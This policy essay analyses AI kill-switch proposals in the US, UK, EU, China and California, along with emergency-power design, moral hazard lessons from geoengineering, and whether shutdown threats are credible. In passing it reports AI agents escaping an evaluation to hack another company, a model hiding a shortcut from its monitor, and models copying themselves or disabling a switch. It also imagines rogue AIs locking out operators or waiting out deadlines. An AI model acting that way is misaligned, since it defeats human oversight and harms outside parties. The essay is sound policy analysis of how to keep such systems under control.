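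Only the second requires harm. A coding assistant that hid a shortcut from its monitor could technically count under the third. The main protection against overreaction is that the order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, but the Secretary would not have to weigh the harm the order might do. The bill mentions the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure only as a factor in writing the general rules for companies. If hospitals relied on a model, an order could be proportionate to the incident and still do more harm than good.

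The company would have to obey while it appealed. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. If the Secretary did not answer, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

A company that disobeyed could face a fine of up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. A fine that size would ruin the smallest company covered, which earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI. But a company earning $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, might prefer to pay it for a week rather than obey. The Secretary would also have to give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before imposing a fine, so the penalty would probably come after the emergency had ended.

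Under the bill, a violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose switch failed during a real emergency could therefore avoid a penalty by fixing the switch within that time.

### Would the Act have covered the July incident?

The sponsors say the bill addresses the problems behind two recent incidents, OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and the hacking abilities of Anthropic's models (Office of Congressman Ted W. Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). But two features of its text make it doubtful that the Secretary could have issued an order in either case.

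The government can issue an order only after the Secretary determines that an incident "has occurred". In the same press release, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, praises the bill for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill uses similar wording for measures that companies might have to prepare, but not for the government's orders.

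The requirement is less strict than it sounds, since three of the four kinds of incident can occur without victims. If a model resisted a shutdown command, the Secretary could act the same day. The gap concerns dangers that don't begin with misbehaviour by the AI, such as a released model that turns out to be able to help someone attack a power station.

A bigger problem is that an incident doesn't count if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and developers would do less of it if every weakness they found could lead to a shutdown order. But OpenAI's agents were in a test throughout the incident. MacKenzie, in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, writes that the models broke out during internal evaluations, and Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* also describes the attack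 as part of an evaluation.

A government lawyer could reply that the bill requires red-teaming to take place "in a controlled environment". The agents' environment was no longer controlled once they had reached Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's lawyers would then cite the words "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. Red-teaming is structured testing that meets three conditions, so "other" testing presumably includes tests that fail one of them, such as the requirement for a controlled environment. A judge might think it absurd to exclude an attack on a real company, but on the text alone, OpenAI would have a good argument.

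If the government won that argument, the attack would probably count as a loss of control, because OpenAI had not intended its agents to hack another company. But an order would have come too late to stop much, because OpenAI was already stopping the runs when it connected them to the intrusion on July 20. An intervention would have been most useful in late May or June, after staff had noticed that the agents had internet access, but everything still looked like part of a test then. Even if the Act had applied, OpenAI would have had 15 days from July 20, until August 4, to report the incident.

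The June case fails in a similar way, because Anthropic said a tester had discovered the flaw in Fable's safeguards, and nobody has linked the flaw to an actual attack. The three cases Anthropic found in its records also happened during tests. An exclusion for testing could therefore cover nearly every incident that made lawmakers want a kill switch.

California already has a narrower exclusion. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to report certain cases in which a model deceives them to get around their controls. It exempts only evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, but not to see whether the agents would escape onto the real internet. Congress could adopt similar wording, or exempt tests only while their effects stay inside the test environment.

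### Other proposals

Feldgoise and colleagues link to four recent kill-switch proposals: the Act, a bill from Representative Tom Kean, Senate bill 5417 and an executive order in California. The Senate's most public argument has been about John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would require every advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch. Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wants the companies to decide when to use it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI could already stop its models but didn't realise for weeks that it needed to. Kennedy's approach would not have fixed that delay, though it would avoid giving the government a new power it could abuse.

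On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the question. Kennedy refused, saying another study would only cause more delay. WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes Kennedy as seeing "no appetite" among Senate Republicans for doing anything.

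Democrats were hardly more hopeful. Senator Mark Warner told the Associated Press, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that the chance to pass anything before the November elections was essentially gone. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and the sponsors will have to start again.

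California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on September 18 to speed up independent oversight and advance the creation of an AI kill switch. This was a change from 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of models costing over $100 million to be able to shut them down. An executive order can direct state agencies, but forcing companies to install a switch would almost certainly take a new law.

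The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. The headline of Hale (2026), *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, quotes a warning that Britain would still be at the mercy of AI from the United States. Britain can't turn off a data centre in Virginia, so this is a fair objection to relying on a national switch. But copies of an AI might also be running in Britain, which makes it a weaker objection to having a switch at all.

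In Britain, ministers might be able to order a shutdown under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make temporary regulations if an emergency "has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur" and existing laws aren't enough. An emergency can include serious disruption of communications or energy supplies. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. No government has used this power, not even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so nobody knows how well it would work against an AI.

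The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the European market. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. This power suits a product that turns out to be unsafe, but it is less useful against a model still in testing in another country, because that model isn't on the European market.

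European officials also worry that outsiders could shut off Europe's critical systems. Chavez quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, as saying that European policy should aim to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over those systems. The June order had just cut off all foreign users of two American models, including allies.

China's government faces the fewest legal obstacles to ordering a shutdown. Its Cybersecurity Law lets the authorities restrict network communications in a particular region to deal with a major threat to public security, if the State Council, the national cabinet, approves. Even before that law, the government cut most of Xinjiang's internet access for about ten months after deadly riots there in July 2009. This legal power and experience make China better prepared to isolate a region that contains a rogue AI, but the Xinjiang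 case also shows that a government can keep an emergency shutdown in place for months.

### Supporters and critics

Supporters of a federal power want a public authority to make the final decision if a company can't or won't act. A company might hesitate because it would lose money and customers by shutting down a popular model. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. The figure comes from the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, and voters may support an off switch without having considered who should control it.

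A better argument for the bill is that the government already has a kill switch of sorts. The June order came with no public standard, no deadline for answering an appeal and no duty to report to Congress. Rozenshtein concludes that if the government wants to switch models on and off, Congress should set standards and a defined process. Lieberman and Collins made a similar argument about section 706 in 2010. Their bill never passed, so section 706 still has none of the limits they proposed.

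CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that compulsory AI kill switches would threaten critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip was an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993, with copies of the keys reserved for the authorities. The researcher Matt Blaze soon found a way to use the encryption while blocking the government's access, and the project failed.

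The comparison is imperfect, because the AI Kill Switch Act would leave the switch with the company instead of giving the government a key. But a switch that can stop a widely used model would be a tempting target for criminals or a hostile state, whoever holds it. A rogue AI could also use it to disable other AI systems defending against it.

Others doubt that the switch would work. In the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen imagine an AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. Semafor notes that models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a switch. These are good reasons to have physical ways of stopping the machines as well, but a software switch could still be useful against the less capable systems that cause trouble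 today.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified. The House bill answers the first question fairly well by naming the Secretary and two officials to consult. It answers the other two poorly, since "structured testing" could exclude the most relevant incidents and "proportionate" takes no account of bystanders.

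Colgan and colleagues would also ask how a shutdown would be carried out. If the Secretary issues a valid order and the company replies that it can't reach the system, the Act provides no next step. Somebody would have to find the building, persuade its operator to cooperate, get a court order if that failed, and then deal with the generators.

### How governments have used internet shutdowns

Plenty of evidence supports the fear of abuse. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, and about 60% of them were linked to armed conflicts or protests. Some governments also shut down the internet to stop students from cheating in exams. Nobody has shut down a country's internet to stop an AI, so nearly all the experience with this power comes from governments that used it on their own people.

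A legal basis doesn't prevent a shutdown from doing harm. Egypt's phone companies cut off their customers in 2011 because the country's telecommunications law obliged them to obey the government's order. An Egyptian court later fined Mubarak and two former officials for the damage to the economy, but a higher court cancelled the fine in 2018.

India is a democracy with detailed safeguards on internet shutdowns. A senior official must sign each order and give reasons, the order can last at most 15 days, and a committee must review it within five days. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that orders must be public and proportionate. Even so, Access Now counted 84 shutdowns in India in 2024, more than anywhere except Myanmar. A time limit is a weak protection if the official who imposed the shutdown can renew it. Kashmir went without fast mobile internet for about 18 months from August 2019 because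 the authorities kept issuing new orders.

American officials have done something similar on a small scale. In August 2011, San Francisco's rail system, BART, cut mobile service in some of its stations to disrupt a planned protest. California then passed a law that generally requires a judge's approval before officials interrupt communications. In an extreme emergency they can act first but must apply to a judge within hours.

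The risk of abuse depends on how broad the power is. Stopping one company's model would do little to silence protesters, so the main danger of a power that narrow is favouritism, which critics suspected in June. A power to close networks or cut electricity could be used against anyone. Claiming that an AI had gone rogue would also be a convenient excuse, because the evidence would be technical, probably secret and hard for a journalist or judge to check in time.

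### Can officials recognise an emergency in time?

Climate researchers have argued about emergency powers for years. Some early supporters of solar geoengineering presented it as an emergency measure in case the climate approached a tipping point, such as the irreversible collapse of an ice sheet. In 2015, Sillmann, Lenton and colleagues rejected this idea in *Climate emergencies do not justify engineering the climate*. Scientists can't reliably tell when a tipping point is near, and a warning might come too late to stop the change. People also disagree about what counts as an emergency, so declaring one is partly a political decision.

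The remedy might not work by then either. McCusker, Battisti and Bitz found in 2015 that particles in the stratosphere might fail to save the West Antarctic ice sheet, because warm ocean water would keep melting it from below. Given these problems, David Keith and Douglas MacMartin proposed that same year to start geoengineering early, at low strength, and adjust it gradually, so that nobody would have to identify the moment of emergency. The early steps of the ladder, such as slowing a suspicious system or cancelling its access, are the equivalent in AI policy. Officials can take these steps on weak evidence because a mistake does little harm.

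Lenton and another group of colleagues later gave a formula for an emergency, in *Climate tipping points: too risky to bet against* (2019):

E = p × D × τ / T

The bad outcome has probability p and would do damage D. People need time τ to react to an alert and have time T left to prevent the outcome. If τ is greater than T, they have lost control of the situation, whatever the initial risk was.

The last part of the formula, τ/T, shows how hard it would be for a government to act in time. An agent with a ten-gigabit connection could copy a one-terabyte model elsewhere in about 15 minutes. If a Secretary took only an hour to consult two other officials and sign an order, τ/T would be 4, and the order would be too late to stop the first copy. An automatic system at the company that cut the connection within a minute would reduce τ/T to about 0.07. The people closest to the machines therefore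 need permission to act first. A government order is more useful in slower emergencies, or when a company refuses to act.

The formula provides no way to determine p. If T is only 15 minutes, officials will feel pressure to act before they know whether the threat is real.

Whoever declares an emergency may also benefit from it. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers*, Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared countries' constitutions and found that natural disasters of similar severity killed more people where the constitution gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency. They thought the most plausible explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. The study undermines the common assumption that a stronger executive saves more people. It doesn't prove that emergency powers caused the extra deaths, because countries that grant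 them may differ in other ways that make disasters deadlier.

A declared emergency can also last for decades. President Carter declared a national emergency over the Iran hostage crisis in November 1979, and every later president renewed it, so it continued for decades after the crisis ended. The emergency is based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which Chavez identifies as one of the main laws that let the United States cut foreigners off from American technology.

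### Designing the power

Existing laws offer several models for an AI shutdown power:

| Law | What must be true | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Communications Act, section 706, for wires | War or a threat of war | The president | Six months after the threat ends |
| US Federal Power Act, section 215A | An attack on the grid is under way or imminent | The president, then the Energy Secretary | 15 days, renewable |
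| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | An incident "has occurred" | The Homeland Security Secretary | None |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | An emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen | Ministers | 30 days, or 7 if Parliament does not approve |
| India's telecommunications rules | A public emergency or a threat to public safety | A senior home affairs official | 15 days, but officials can issue a new order |

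The British trigger is better than the one in the House bill because it allows action before the harm begins, but it is also easier to abuse, since almost anything might be "about to occur". A sensible compromise would let officials act on an imminent threat if the measure affects only one company's system, but require much stronger evidence for any measure that affects the public. The trigger should also cover tests that have gone wrong, as soon as they affect anyone outside.

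Who decides should also depend on how many people the measure would harm. An engineer should be able to stop their own company's machines without asking anyone. One minister or Secretary might be enough to order a company to stop its machines. A regional blackout should require several people to agree, so that one mistaken official can't cause it. At least one of them should come from outside the current government, such as a judge, who has less to gain from the emergency.

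Chavez suggests useful limits for American orders that cut off allies, and most would suit domestic orders too. The government would have to name the legal authority it was using and choose the narrowest measure that would deal with the problem. It would try lesser steps first, such as slowing the service or handing it over under supervision. Health care and other essential public services would keep running even during a full cut-off. This last protection needs an exception, because a hospital can't safely keep using a model that is out of control. The House bill mentions a better option, moving such users to a backup or an earlier version.

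A shutdown order has to be reviewed quickly, but the review must not delay the shutdown. California's communications law lets officials act first in an extreme emergency, then requires them to justify the action to a judge within hours. The House bill also keeps the order in force during an appeal, but the company must first appeal to the official who issued the order, and the appeal is denied if that official doesn't answer. It would be fairer if the order ended when the official didn't answer, at least where the company had shown that its system was under control.

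Every power in the table has some kind of time limit except the one proposed in the House bill, which would let a shutdown continue indefinitely. The company would have 60 days to go to court. After that, the bill would give it no way to challenge the shutdown, even if it had fixed the fault. India's experience suggests that renewal should require new evidence and the approval of someone who didn't sign the original order.

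An automatic deadline could also be dangerous, because a rogue AI that knew the date could hide until then. Separate time limits may solve this. Cuts to people's electricity or internet access should lapse within days unless a legislature or court extends them, but an order to keep one dangerous model switched off could safely last longer.

The House bill also doesn't name anyone who can order a restart. It requires the company to preserve the model's weights, which would make a restart possible. The company would want to restart early because it loses money every day the model is off. The official who ordered the shutdown might delay, since restarting too soon would bring more blame than restarting too late. An independent technical body could decide when the model is safe to run again. Restoring power and communications to the public is a separate decision, and people going without them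 should have some say in it through their elected representatives.

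## Does having a last resort make people less careful?

In most experiments on solar geoengineering, people didn't become less willing to cut emissions when they learned that a last resort exists, though they may if they expect it to work very well. Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment on AI shutdowns. The climate studies also provide little evidence about the companies and governments that decide how carefully to develop AI.

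### What moral hazard means

Economists use "moral hazard" for the way insurance can weaken a person's reasons to take care. A homeowner with full fire insurance gains less from replacing old wiring, because the insurer would pay for the damage and can't easily check the wiring. Andrews, Delton and Kline (2024), in *Climate Games*, give the example of someone who gets a job with good health insurance and takes up skydiving. They call this moral hazard only if the likely injuries would cost more than the policy pays.

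Safety engineers have a similar idea called risk compensation, which holds that drivers with seat belts or better brakes take more risks. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises a review by Hedlund, who found that this happens only in some situations, depending on how visible the safety measure is, how effective people think it is, whether they have a motive to change their behaviour, and how much control they have.

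Merk and Wagner call "moral hazard" a misnomer in climate policy, where the strict economic definition doesn't fit. The insurance meaning fits a drastic AI shutdown fairly well, because a developer decides how much care to take and the public would bear most of the losses from a blackout. With a narrow kill switch, the developer keeps some reason to be careful because it loses revenue while its model is off, much as a policyholder has to pay the first part of a claim.

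People who worry about moral hazard may be making any of three claims:

- Individuals take less care because they feel protected.
- Governments weaken prevention because they expect to have a remedy later.
- Interested parties use the remedy as an excuse to avoid costly rules, whether or not they believe it would work.

A survey can test whether individuals relax, but it can't show what a cabinet or an oil company will do.

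### When taking less care makes sense

Taking less care isn't always a mistake. Suppose an AI company could spend $3 million on extra testing that would cut the chance of a serious incident from 2% to 1%. An incident would do $500 million of damage, and the company would have to pay for all of it. The testing would prevent $5 million of damage on average, so it is worth the cost.

Suppose the company has a kill switch that would halve the damage. Testing would then prevent only $2.5 million of damage on average, so the company could sensibly skip it. But if the switch really prevents only a tenth of the damage, skipping testing leaves the company worse off than if it had no switch.

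| Situation | Cost of testing | Average damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No switch, with testing | $3 million | $5 million | $8 million |
| Switch halves the damage, no testing | None | $5 million | $5 million |
| Company expects the switch to halve the damage, but it prevents a tenth; no testing | None | $9 million | $9 million |

The worry about moral hazard is therefore strongest for a remedy that doesn't work as well as people believe.

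*The Geoengineering Put* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) applies this reasoning to the climate. In its economic model, the best carbon tax reflects the harm that additional carbon dioxide will do. If people expect geoengineering to limit that harm, the best tax today is about 3.4% lower, and fossil fuel companies are worth 6.5% more. But the model also includes a 0.5% chance each year that geoengineering stops for good, which adds up to about 22% over 50 years. As carbon accumulates, each extra tonne would make the termination shock worse, so the best tax eventually becomes higher than it would be without geoengineering.

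People are still better off with geoengineering in the main version of the model, though not if a stop is very likely and would do great damage even at moderate carbon levels. Hartzmark and Shue stress that many of their inputs are poorly understood. Something similar should hold for AI. The more people depend on AI, the more harm a shutdown would do, and the less having that option can justify cutting back on prevention.

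Even a remedy that works can do harm if governments can't commit to future policies in advance. Acemoglu and Rafey (2018), in *Mirage on the Horizon*, modelled energy companies deciding whether to invest in cleaner technology. The investment pays off only if future carbon taxes are high. Progress in geoengineering makes the carbon already in the air less harmful, so a future government will want a lower tax. The companies foresee this and invest less now. Under some conditions, the environment and people's welfare both end up worse than they would have been without the progress. AI developers might likewise invest less in making their systems controllable if they expected a government with a kill switch to relax its other rules.

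### What people do when they hear about a last resort

Merk et al. (2016), in *Knowledge about adding aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, gave 658 Germans €10 each in an online experiment. Participants could keep the money or spend some of it on carbon offsets, at €1 for every 50 kilograms of carbon dioxide. One group had read only about climate change, and a second had also read about the risks and benefits of putting particles in the stratosphere. A third read a longer text about climate change, in case reading more made a difference.

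People who had read about the particles bought 4.6 offsets on average, compared with 4.0 in the basic group and 4.2 in the group with the longer text. These differences could be due to chance. After the researchers adjusted for education, beliefs and other factors, people who had read about the particles bought about 0.8 more offsets than the basic group, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Even those who thought the particles would be effective bought no fewer. 42% said that learning about the particles had made them more alarmed about climate change, and 3% said it had made them less alarmed. Merk et al. think people mainly saw the technology as a threat and wanted to make it unnecessary.

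Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, asked 1,571 Americans how they would vote on a national carbon tax costing the average person $10 a month. Support was 68.7% among people who had read about geoengineering and 65.5% among those who had not. The difference was 3.5 percentage points after adjustments, and it came from people with egalitarian or community-minded views. Those who favoured hierarchy or individualism barely responded. The vote was hypothetical, so nobody had to pay the tax.

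Both studies found a clear increase only after adjustments. Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025) criticise those adjustments in *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*. Some of them used answers people gave after reading about geoengineering, which the reading could have changed. Merk et al. also excluded nearly half of the people who finished, mostly for answering too quickly. The two studies are therefore decent evidence that people didn't slacken, but weak evidence that they tried harder.

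Antoan and colleagues avoided the problem by adjusting only for earlier answers and registering their analysis plan in advance. They randomly assigned 2,509 Americans to read about geoengineering, cutting emissions, both or neither. Reading about geoengineering had no clear effect on average support for eight climate policies. But it made people less confident that technology could solve climate change without large cuts in emissions, and more worried that failing to cut emissions would lead to the use of harmful, unproven technologies. Merk and Wagner tested appeals for climate action on about 340,000 Facebook users and also found that mentioning geoengineering made little difference.

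How the remedy is described seems to matter a great deal. Antoan and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Raimi and others in which Americans became less supportive of cutting emissions after reading a very optimistic text about geoengineering, which suggested that "we wouldn't have to do much more" about climate change. A more moderate text had no such effect.

In an experiment by Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026), reported in *Climate Intervention and Mitigation*, players decided how much to contribute to preventing climate damage, while the researchers varied how well geoengineering worked and how certain its effects were. Players generally contributed more when geoengineering was available, as Cherry had also found in an earlier game. But contributions fell significantly as the technology became more effective and its effects more certain. Players who stood to gain most from it tended to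 contribute less, while those it could hurt contributed more to reduce the need for it.

Some of that decline may be sensible, because an effective remedy leaves less damage to prevent. The decline becomes a problem when people overestimate the remedy, as Raimi's optimistic readers seem to have done.

### Officials who expect others to relax

Leaders may withhold a useful remedy because they expect it to make others careless. Andrews and colleagues tested this in a game first reported in *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (2022).

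They recruited players online and put them in groups of five. Four "citizens" each had 100 tokens, worth a cent apiece, and would lose them all in a disaster unless the group paid in 160 tokens. The fifth player, a "policymaker", had 60 tokens at risk and couldn't contribute, but could try geoengineering at no cost, which would prevent the disaster if it worked and leave the group no worse off if it failed. The policymaker knew the chance of success, which ranged from 10% to 90%, while the citizens learned only whether the policymaker had tried it.

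Citizens paid in the same amount either way, but the policymakers evidently expected them not to. When geoengineering had a 90% chance of working, 99% of policymakers used it. When the chance was 10%, only 39% did, even though it was free to use and could have saved everyone's money.

In a second experiment, the researchers didn't tell some citizens the possible chances of success, which left room for wishful thinking. Citizens still contributed about 50 tokens on average, more than the 40 each that the group needed. They gave very slightly more when nobody mentioned geoengineering, but Andrews and colleagues doubt that the difference means much.

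The policymakers' fear was reasonable, because trying a remedy that fails nine times in ten would have been a bad idea if the citizens had stopped paying. But the policymakers misjudged how the citizens would behave. Officials might make the same mistake if they refuse to plan for an AI emergency for fear that a plan would make developers careless. The game is a poor guide to whether officials should ever use a blackout, though, because geoengineering in the game was free and couldn't backfire.

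### Governments, companies and excuses

Olaf Corry, who studies the politics of climate change, doubts that these experiments settle the matter. Antoan and colleagues concluded that worries about moral hazard should not discourage geoengineering research. In an online discussion of their study, Corry replied that public opinion doesn't determine climate policy. Polls consistently show that most Americans want faster cuts in emissions, but this hasn't happened. He argued that decisions about geoengineering would depend more on elites, companies and markets.

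Douglas MacMartin, who researches geoengineering, agreed that surveys are a poor guide to government policy, but doubted that people would see geoengineering as permission to keep emitting, any more than they run red lights because their cars have airbags.

Michael MacCracken, a climate scientist, gave a different reason not to worry, which is that countries are unlikely to return to coal and oil now that solar and wind power are the cheapest sources of electricity. Corry answered that existing investments, high short-term profits and lobbying still protect fossil fuels. AI developers have even less financial incentive to choose the safer option, since careful testing usually takes longer and costs more than careless testing.

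An online participant also has no shareholders, voters or competitors to worry about. Most of the experiments measure how people react to a few paragraphs, often within minutes, whereas a company may spend years lobbying against a rule. Evidence about companies and governments would have to come from their spending, internal documents and politicians' votes.

People can use a remedy as an excuse without believing it works, which makes this behaviour especially hard to study. In a Jordan Times commentary, Acemoglu notes that Bill Gates doubts whether solar and wind power will be enough, and suggests that such doubts will appeal to politicians who don't want to disrupt coal-mining communities. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns of "safetywashing", or making a product or company look safer than it is. A developer could advertise its kill switch while opposing compulsory testing,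 even if its engineers knew the switch might fail.

### Would a kill switch make AI developers less careful?

There seems to be no direct evidence on whether a legal kill switch would lead developers, legislators or the public to accept riskier AI systems.

Hedlund's four conditions suggest that carelessness is a greater concern among developers than among the public. A developer knows about the switch it built, controls how the system is tested and released, and has a strong motive to take risks if its rivals are moving quickly. Most people have little control over AI development, so they have few precautions to drop.

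*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence that danger to oneself may not be enough to keep a competitor careful. Players in a simulated race often chose unsafe development, which was faster and paid better, even when the risk to themselves was at its highest setting. However, the experiment didn't include a kill switch, and the players were not AI developers.

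An easy way to undo mistakes could further tempt people to be careless. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) considers software that automatically reverses an AI agent's errors. Developers might then let the agent guess more often, because users would see fewer interruptions and the burden of the constant repairs would fall on somebody else. The paper proposes counting every reversal against the agent's reputation, much as airlines record near misses even when nobody is hurt.

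Insurers limit moral hazard by leaving customers with part of the loss, inspecting their property and refusing the worst risks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that if governments require insurance for the most advanced AI, a narrow and restrictive requirement would work better than a broad and permissive one. Similarly, if developers had to report every emergency use of a kill switch and pay for the damage to others, they would have less reason to treat the switch as a substitute for testing.

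In its tests before the July 2026 break-in, OpenAI wrongly trusted a barrier. But it had removed some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and it might have done so even if it had trusted the test environment less. The case therefore doesn't show that the barrier made OpenAI less careful.

Legislators might treat a kill switch as an easy substitute for more demanding rules. Bambauer and Nguyen argue in the Washington Examiner that AI regulation should focus on rigorous testing, secure design and resilience, and that a kill switch would not solve the problem its supporters fear. It is too early to tell whether kill-switch proposals are displacing such rules in Congress, where the kill-switch bills have stalled.

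The public doesn't seem to have relaxed so far. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September 2026 poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused. But the poll came after the summer's incidents, which could have alarmed people much more than talk of a shutdown switch reassured them.

A more radical objection is that a safety measure could make the eventual disaster worse. *AI Safety* (2024) describes a rock climber who is certain to fall sooner or later. Chalk makes each move safer, so the climber is higher up when the fall comes. Similarly, a shutdown switch that contained every small AI failure might allow companies to keep building more powerful systems until one escaped and nobody could stop it.

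This follows only if a serious failure is certain and would do more damage the later it came. If people used the extra time to make failure less likely, the switch could prevent the disaster instead of delaying it. People can also learn from a small failure that is stopped before it does its full damage. The July break-in prompted OpenAI to change its monitoring, even though the company had already stopped the agents.

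### The case for preparing openly

Talking about a drastic remedy may draw attention to the problem behind it. Wagner and Zizzamia (2022), in *Green Moral Hazards*, call this an "inverse moral hazard" and advise opponents of geoengineering to use it. People who learn that a government has a plan to black out their city might reasonably ask what it is doing to avoid having to use that plan.

Fabre and Wagner show in a model how fear of a remedy could also influence governments, but only while people are uncertain how dangerous the remedy is. If some countries think geoengineering would be catastrophic, they may agree to larger emissions cuts so that nobody resorts to it. Research showing that geoengineering is safe would remove this pressure, and the countries might then rely on it even if cutting emissions would be better for everyone. Research confirming the danger could also weaken the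 agreement, because nobody would expect any country to use geoengineering.

British campaigners have used a proposed shutdown power to draw attention to the danger from AI. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a proposal to let a minister order British data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. The amendment also defines "superintelligence", which ControlAI says could be a first in law. Alex Sobel, the MP who worked with the group on the proposal, called the gap between the threats and the country's preparedness "untenable".

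Sobel is right about preparedness. Some AI emergencies could happen even if most developers were careful, because one careless company or a criminal with a stolen model might be enough to cause one. Leaving everyone without a plan in order to keep developers cautious would punish people who have no say in how developers behave. MacMartin objects to blocking geoengineering research on similar moral grounds, arguing that it amounts to saying rich people won't cut emissions unless they see enough poor people dying.

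### Where false confidence would do the most harm

How much slackening a remedy can offset depends on how well it works. If a shutdown would stop a share s of disasters, it stops doing any good overall once carelessness raises the number of potential disasters by

s / (1 − s)

A shutdown that stopped half of all disasters would still help unless carelessness doubled their number. If it stopped one in ten, an 11% increase would cancel the benefit. If it stopped one in a hundred, an increase of about 1% would be enough. These figures don't include the harm that the shutdown itself would do.

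A developer's off switch for models on its own servers may stop a large share of ordinary incidents, so it would probably be worth having even if it made some engineers less careful. The tradeoff is much worse for an AI that has spread worldwide, since Vermeer found no existing tool that would reliably stop one. A government that released a riskier system because it believed in a global off switch would lose the protection of being careful and gain almost none from the switch.

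The phrase "kill switch" makes this mistake easier to make, because people use it for both situations and it suggests an instant and certain remedy. The phrase somewhat resembles the optimistic text in Raimi's experiment. A company could truthfully demonstrate that it can stop its own model in seconds, and a minister might conclude that someone could also stop a stolen copy in another country.

Daniel Bodansky and Andy Parker have called research the cure for moral hazard in geoengineering, in an essay discussed in Issues in Science and Technology's *Solar Climate Intervention*. Research on AI shutdowns could have the same effect if it keeps finding that the most drastic measures are unreliable. Vermeer's results give developers and officials a reason to spend more on prevention, but only if they know about the results.

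## Would a threat of drastic shutdown be believed?

People have reason to doubt a government's threat of a drastic shutdown if carrying it out would hurt the government more than backing down. The economist Thomas Schelling studied this problem during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union threatened each other with a nuclear war that neither was likely to survive. A government might threaten an AI company, a rival state or even an AI with a shutdown, and each would have different reasons to doubt the threat.

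### Why a threat can unravel

Suppose a government tells a company to stop running a risky AI system and threatens to black out the region around its data centres if it refuses. The table shows what each side gains or loses, in arbitrary points.

| What happens | Government | Company |
|---|---|---|
| The company stops the system | 0 | 0 |
| The company refuses and the government backs down | −4 | +3 |
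| The company refuses and the government orders the blackout | −10 | −10 |

Once the company has refused, the threat has failed. The government would then lose 10 points by imposing a blackout but only 4 by backing down, so it backs down. The company can predict this, so it refuses and gains 3 points, even though a blackout would hurt it badly.

In practice the company can't be sure what the government will do. If q is the chance that the government goes ahead, the company's average result from refusing is

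3(1 − q) − 10q

This is negative if q is above 3/13, or about 23%, so the government doesn't have to convince the company that a blackout is certain, or even likely.

The example assumes that the blackout would only punish the company. If it would also stop a dangerous AI, the government might have good reason to order it anyway. A threat to order a shutdown that would prevent more deaths than it caused is believable without any special effort, so the doubt applies mainly to self-harming countermeasures.

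### Making the threat believable

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling described several ways to make a doubtful threat believable, all of which carry risks.

A government can commit itself in advance, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it to show that it can't retreat. In the example, a law or a public promise would have to make backing down at least 6 points more painful. But if officials can't cancel the order, the blackout will go ahead even if engineers later discover that the alarm was false. A commitment also can't deter anyone who hasn't heard of it.

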